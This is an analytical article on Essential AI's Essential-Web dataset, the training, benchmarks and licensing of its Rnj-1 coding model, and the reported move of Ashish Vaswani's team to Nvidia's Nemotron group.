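The small model's average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.71 on a random sample, against 0.74 for the larger model it imitated. Its weakest category was damage from text conversion, where it agreed with the other models 79% of the time. Chance alone would give 71%, so kappa was only 0.27. The researchers also asked six people to label documents, and each person agreed more with the AI models than with the other people. This shows that people find the task hard to do consistently, but not that the models' labels are correct.

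To test the data, the researchers pretrained models with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, then continued training on 80 billion tokens from each specialised dataset. They compared the results with the best existing collections of filtered web pages. The table gives the differences in average benchmark score for the new labels alone and for the labels combined with a quality score from an earlier project. The headline results come from the combined method.

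| Subject | Labels alone | Labels plus an earlier quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | −10.8% | −8.0% |
| Web code | −2.4% | +14.3% |
| Science and engineering (STEM) | +5.1% | +24.5% |
| Medicine | −0.6% | +8.6% |

The headline gains therefore depend heavily on the earlier score. The dataset includes that score for every collection except maths, so users can still build the others with a simple search. For maths, the researchers had to run a rival project's classifier over 116 million documents, and the resulting collection still fell short of that project's dataset.

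The percentages also make the gains look larger than they are. The 24.5% improvement in STEM was a rise from 27.7% to 34.5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%. Nearly all the improvement in web code came from computer science exam questions, while scores for writing code hardly changed. Even so, matching or beating specialised datasets with a search that takes minutes to write is a useful result, especially for researchers who can't afford to label the web themselves. Essential AI also released the labelling model, which makes Essential-Web a much fuller example of open science than a release of weights alone.

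Anyone can download the data, but the licence is less clear. Essential AI's *Essential-Web* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. AWS's *Essential-Web v1.0* page, in Amazon's registry of open data, lists the Open Data Commons attribution licence instead, with an instruction to follow Common Crawl's terms as well. Both licences allow commercial use, so the difference probably matters little to most users. The rights to the text itself are more uncertain, because the AWS page applies its licence only to Essential AI's own contributions, and the company can't grant rights to billions of web pages that other people wrote.

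## What did Rnj-1 deliver, and how did observers read the change?

Essential AI released Rnj-1 in early December 2025 as a base model and an instruct model, both with 8.3 billion parameters. The company built it mainly for code, maths and science.

Rnj-1 has a conventional design. Essential AI's model card, *Rnj-1* (the document that accompanies the model's weights), describes it as similar to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Most layers of Gemma 3 use only recent text, while every layer of Rnj-1 can use the whole context, which is the text the model can take into account at once, up to 32,000 tokens.

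Long contexts take a lot of memory. For each token it has read, Rnj-1 stores two lists of 128 numbers for each of 8 attention heads (the parts that weigh earlier words) in each of 32 layers, or 65,536 numbers in all. At two bytes per number, a full context needs about 4.3 gigabytes, roughly as much as the model's weights when compressed to four bits per parameter. A laptop with barely enough memory for the model will therefore struggle with long documents.

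### How did Essential AI train it?

Essential AI pretrained Rnj-1 on 8.4 trillion tokens, in sequences of up to 8,000 tokens. It then trained the model on another 380 billion tokens to extend the context to 32,000 tokens, and on a final 150 billion tokens of example answers to produce the instruct model. The company used the Muon optimizer throughout, with pretraining batches of 18 million tokens, slightly larger than any in its own Muon study.

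Essential AI estimates pretraining compute with the formula from its reflection study, 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software calculates the gradient. For Rnj-1 this gives:

6 × (8.3 × 10⁹) × (8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ operations

That is a little over a third of the compute behind the most heavily trained OLMo-2 checkpoint in the reflection study. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for AMD's MI300X, the run would take about 290,000 chip-hours, or 24 days on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $600,000. This rough estimate suggests that the final run used a small part of the company's money, and that salaries and earlier experiments cost much more.

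Essential AI trained Rnj-1 on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, roughly 50 times the rule of thumb for minimizing error with a given amount of training compute. Developers often train small models far past that point because the extra training happens once, while a small model takes less compute every time someone uses it.

In its December 2025 post, the company also described two bets about how to teach a model to code. One was to model program execution, so that Rnj-1 would learn what code does when it runs. Given a program that sets *x* to 3 and doubles it twice, for example, a model with this skill should predict 6 and then 12. The other was to model how programmers revise code, since finished files don't show how someone found a bug and changed three lines to fix it.

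Rnj-1 did well on tests related to both bets. It beat comparable models at working out a program's output from its input and its input from its output, and it was unusually good at fixing bugs. But Essential AI admitted that it could not separate the effects of the two bets. That would have required training similar models without one ingredient or the other, and at full size each would have cost about as much as Rnj-1.

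### How good was it?

The company's best result was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. The instruct model fixed 104 of them (20.8%). According to The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model*, Qwen 3 8B, an Alibaba model of about the same size, fixed 4.5% in Essential AI's own tests. Both models used a simple program to run terminal commands and read the results.

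For this comparison, Essential AI turned off Qwen 3 8B's ability to reason at length before answering. This is arguably fair, since Rnj-1 has no such mode and long reasoning takes more compute. But someone choosing a model to fix bugs would want to know how well Qwen does with reasoning on. Essential AI also ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting. The model card calls Rnj-1 "an order of magnitude stronger" than models of its size on this benchmark, but its score was 4.6 times Qwen's.

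Rnj-1 also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder in the same setup. That is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, though the other two models were about a year old. The best closed models of the time fixed more than 70% of the bugs.

Another concern is that the test's bugs and their fixes come from public projects, so a model trained on a large collection of code revisions may have seen some of the answers. The model card describes no check for this. The problem affects every coding model, but Essential AI's emphasis on revisions makes it more pressing here.

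Rnj-1's lead was much smaller on shorter programming exercises. Aigazine, a technology news site, lists scores of 83.5 on HumanEval+, 75.7 on MBPP+ and 57.1 on BigCodeBench. It describes the model as ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and competitive with Google's Gemma 3 12B.

Essential AI kept post-training light on purpose, so that other people could adapt the model to their own work. As evidence that there was room to improve, it let the instruct model try hard problems eight times and reported pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of the eight attempts were correct, the usual estimate is:

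pass@*k* = 1 − C(8 − *c*, *k*) / C(8, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With two correct attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. A large gap between the two means the model can often find a right answer but doesn't do so reliably, which is a good starting point for RL.

The model card lists some weaknesses. Rnj-1 tends to write code even when not asked to, especially without an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". It is not built for recalling facts. It also sometimes misidentifies itself as another company's model, which Essential AI attributes partly to text by or about those models in its web data.

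One user had more basic trouble, reporting on Essential AI's Hugging Face page for the instruct model that it produced gibberish when asked to use tools in Cline, a coding assistant the company recommends. The user was running a compressed copy through a separate program, Ollama, so the fault may not have been in the model, but people who download small models often run them this way.

Small open models have also improved, and a year after Rnj-1's release, its 20.8% is a poor guide to what they can do. Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 Nano in the same month as Rnj-1. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, so it needs more memory than Rnj-1 but less computation. According to MEA Tech Watch's *NVIDIA Debuts Nemotron 3 Family of Open Models*, its context is a million tokens, about 30 times as long as Rnj-1's.

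### How open was the release?

Essential AI released Rnj-1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a large client could build on it without paying the company. Vaswani's June interview had left open whether large clients would have to pay, and the licence settled that question at least for Rnj-1.

| Item | Published with Rnj-1? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, for the base and instruct models, plus a compressed version for laptops |
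| Training settings | Yes, including learning rates, batch sizes and the length of each stage |
| Code for running the model as a bug-fixing agent | Yes |
| Training data | No |
| Training code | No |
| Checkpoints from during pretraining | No |
| Technical report | Promised, but apparently never published |
| Safety tests | No |

The base model is a useful part of this release. Many developers publish only the instruct version, which is harder to study or retrain because post-training has already changed its behaviour. Essential AI also describes its training settings in more detail than many companies do. Another team using Muon could copy the learning-rate schedule, which rises to 0.002 over the first 5,000 steps, stays there until step 230,000, and then falls to a hundredth of that by step 380,000.

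The missing items matter more for science. Essential AI had published Essential-Web six months earlier, but the model card doesn't list the sources of Rnj-1's 8.4 trillion tokens, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training. Outsiders also can't find out whether the execution data or the revision data helped more, which was probably the most interesting question about the model. And without checkpoints, they can't run the company's own reflection study on Rnj-1.

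I would call Rnj-1 a generous open-weights release but not open science. The lack of safety tests is a little surprising, since the company demonstrated the model fixing a security vulnerability.

### How did outsiders read the change?

AMD saw the company's work as a challenge to the industry's focus on RL. In its article on the reflection study, AMD wrote that the discovery "redefines the starting point for reasoning in language models". AMD was not a neutral observer, since it had invested in Essential AI. Bloomberg's September 2025 profile, whose headline mentioned Vaswani's fear of a plateau, also presented him as doubting the industry's direction.

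Rnj-1 partly supports this reading. The model card mentions no RL, and the stage that produced the instruct model used less than 2% of the training tokens. But Essential AI also advertised how much room it had left for further training, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought RL was unimportant. It seems to have bet that it could add more by building a good base model and leaving the RL to others.

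Coverage of the release mostly presented Rnj-1 as an American open model that did well for its size. Aigazine repeated the company's aim of bringing American open-source AI "at par with the best in the world". The Decoder emphasised that a small model from a co-author of the Transformer paper had beaten much larger ones. Rnj-1 was a modest addition to American open models, though, because Google and OpenAI had already released open weights and the Allen Institute's OLMo-2 was more open. Its contribution was a small model that worked well as a coding agent.

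A profile of Vaswani on the website Prometheus Root is less flattering. It says the company pitched AI agents for businesses and then "stayed quiet for two years before shipping anything substantial". On this view, the turn to research looks like a retreat from a product that never appeared. The profile is a weak source, and it unfairly discounts the papers and the 24-trillion-token dataset that Essential AI published before Rnj-1. But it is probably right about the office software. Essential AI gave up little revenue by changing course, which must have made the decision easier.

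These accounts are compatible, since a startup whose product was making no progress could sincerely believe in pretraining and also see that the United States wanted more open models. The accounts differ more in what they imply about the company's future. If the change was a scientific bet, Essential AI needed enough money to continue until the research succeeded, and it seems to have run short.

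### The reported move to Nvidia

About six months after the release, Vaswani reportedly left for Nvidia. In a post from around 20 June, *@sharongoldman on Backlist* (2026), the journalist Sharon Goldman cited sources who confirmed that he and other members of the team had joined the group that builds Nvidia's Nemotron models. She called it an acqui-hire, a deal in which a company takes on a startup's staff rather than buying it for its products. She gave two possible reasons, "funding challenges" and a wish to take Vaswani and his team away from AMD.

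Goldman covers the industry closely and had co-written the report on Parmar's move to Anthropic, so I think the main claim is probably true. But her sources are anonymous, and neither Nvidia nor Essential AI appears to have confirmed the deal. The price, the number of people who moved and what the investors received are unknown. It is also unclear whether anything remains of Essential AI as a business.

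Funding trouble is plausible. A year earlier, Vaswani was still looking for clients and a new investor, Das reported. Essential AI then gave its main model away. A larger model would have cost much more than Rnj-1, and there is no public record of a new funding round to pay for it.

The AMD motive is more speculative but plausible. Most AI developers train on Nvidia's chips and write their software for them, so AMD needs respected researchers to show that its chips are a practical alternative. Essential AI had done this for AMD since 2023. Hiring Vaswani would give Nvidia a famous researcher and deprive AMD of a good advertisement. But Nvidia had also invested in Essential AI, so it already knew the team and might have wanted to hire them regardless of AMD.

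Nvidia has made several much larger deals for people and technology. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in August to pay Poolside, another developer of AI models, $6 billion to license its model-building software. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of the startup's staff and invested $1 billion in the remaining company. Poolside told investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire, and its three founders stayed. Nvidia had earlier paid $20 billion for technology and engineers from the AI chip designer Groq, and about $900 million in a similar deal with the hardware startup Enfabrica.

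Such arrangements can avoid the regulatory review that a full purchase may bring. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia was in early talks in October that might lead to an acqui-hire of Reflection AI, an American developer of open models. These deals make the report about Essential AI more plausible, but they don't reveal the terms of any deal it made. Poolside's investors expect to share $6 billion, and nothing suggests that Essential AI's investors received a comparable amount.

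### What is Nemotron?

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open language models, built by a team that Bryan Catanzaro leads (Fortune, 2026). Vaswani may still have trouble getting enough chips at Nvidia. In April, Catanzaro said that his researchers' main complaint was that they wanted more GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sometimes had to tell him that the chips were already sold.

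Even so, Nvidia builds Nemotron at a scale Essential AI could not have reached. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed The Information's report that Nvidia was developing a new generation of Nemotron to compete with the best open models. A trillion-parameter model would be about 120 times the size of Rnj-1. On 1 December, Nvidia said that the family's first model, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027.

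Nvidia develops these models with help from the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that contribute data and expertise. Reflection AI is a member, and Nvidia recently added partners that work on cybersecurity. The coalition puts into practice some of the collaboration Vaswani had called for, although one very large company, Nvidia, leads it and sells the chips the models run on.

Nemotron may also be more open than Rnj-1. MEA Tech Watch reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Nemotron 3 Nano the most open model of its size. So the move to Nvidia needn't mean Vaswani gave up on openness, even if it ended his attempt to pursue it through a startup.

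### What happened to Rnj-1?

Interest in Rnj-1 faded fairly quickly. At one point in 2026, the AI price-comparison site CloudPrice listed about 735,000 total downloads of the instruct model, but only 6,591 in the previous 30 days. Automated systems can download the same model many times, so probably far fewer than 735,000 people tried it.

OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to companies that host models, offered Rnj-1 for 15 cents per million tokens. Its *EssentialAI* page shows that no provider has served the instruct model since 23 July 2026. Low demand would be enough to explain why the last provider stopped, though it did so about a month after Goldman's report. Anyone who has the weights can still run Rnj-1, adapt it and share copies under the Apache licence.
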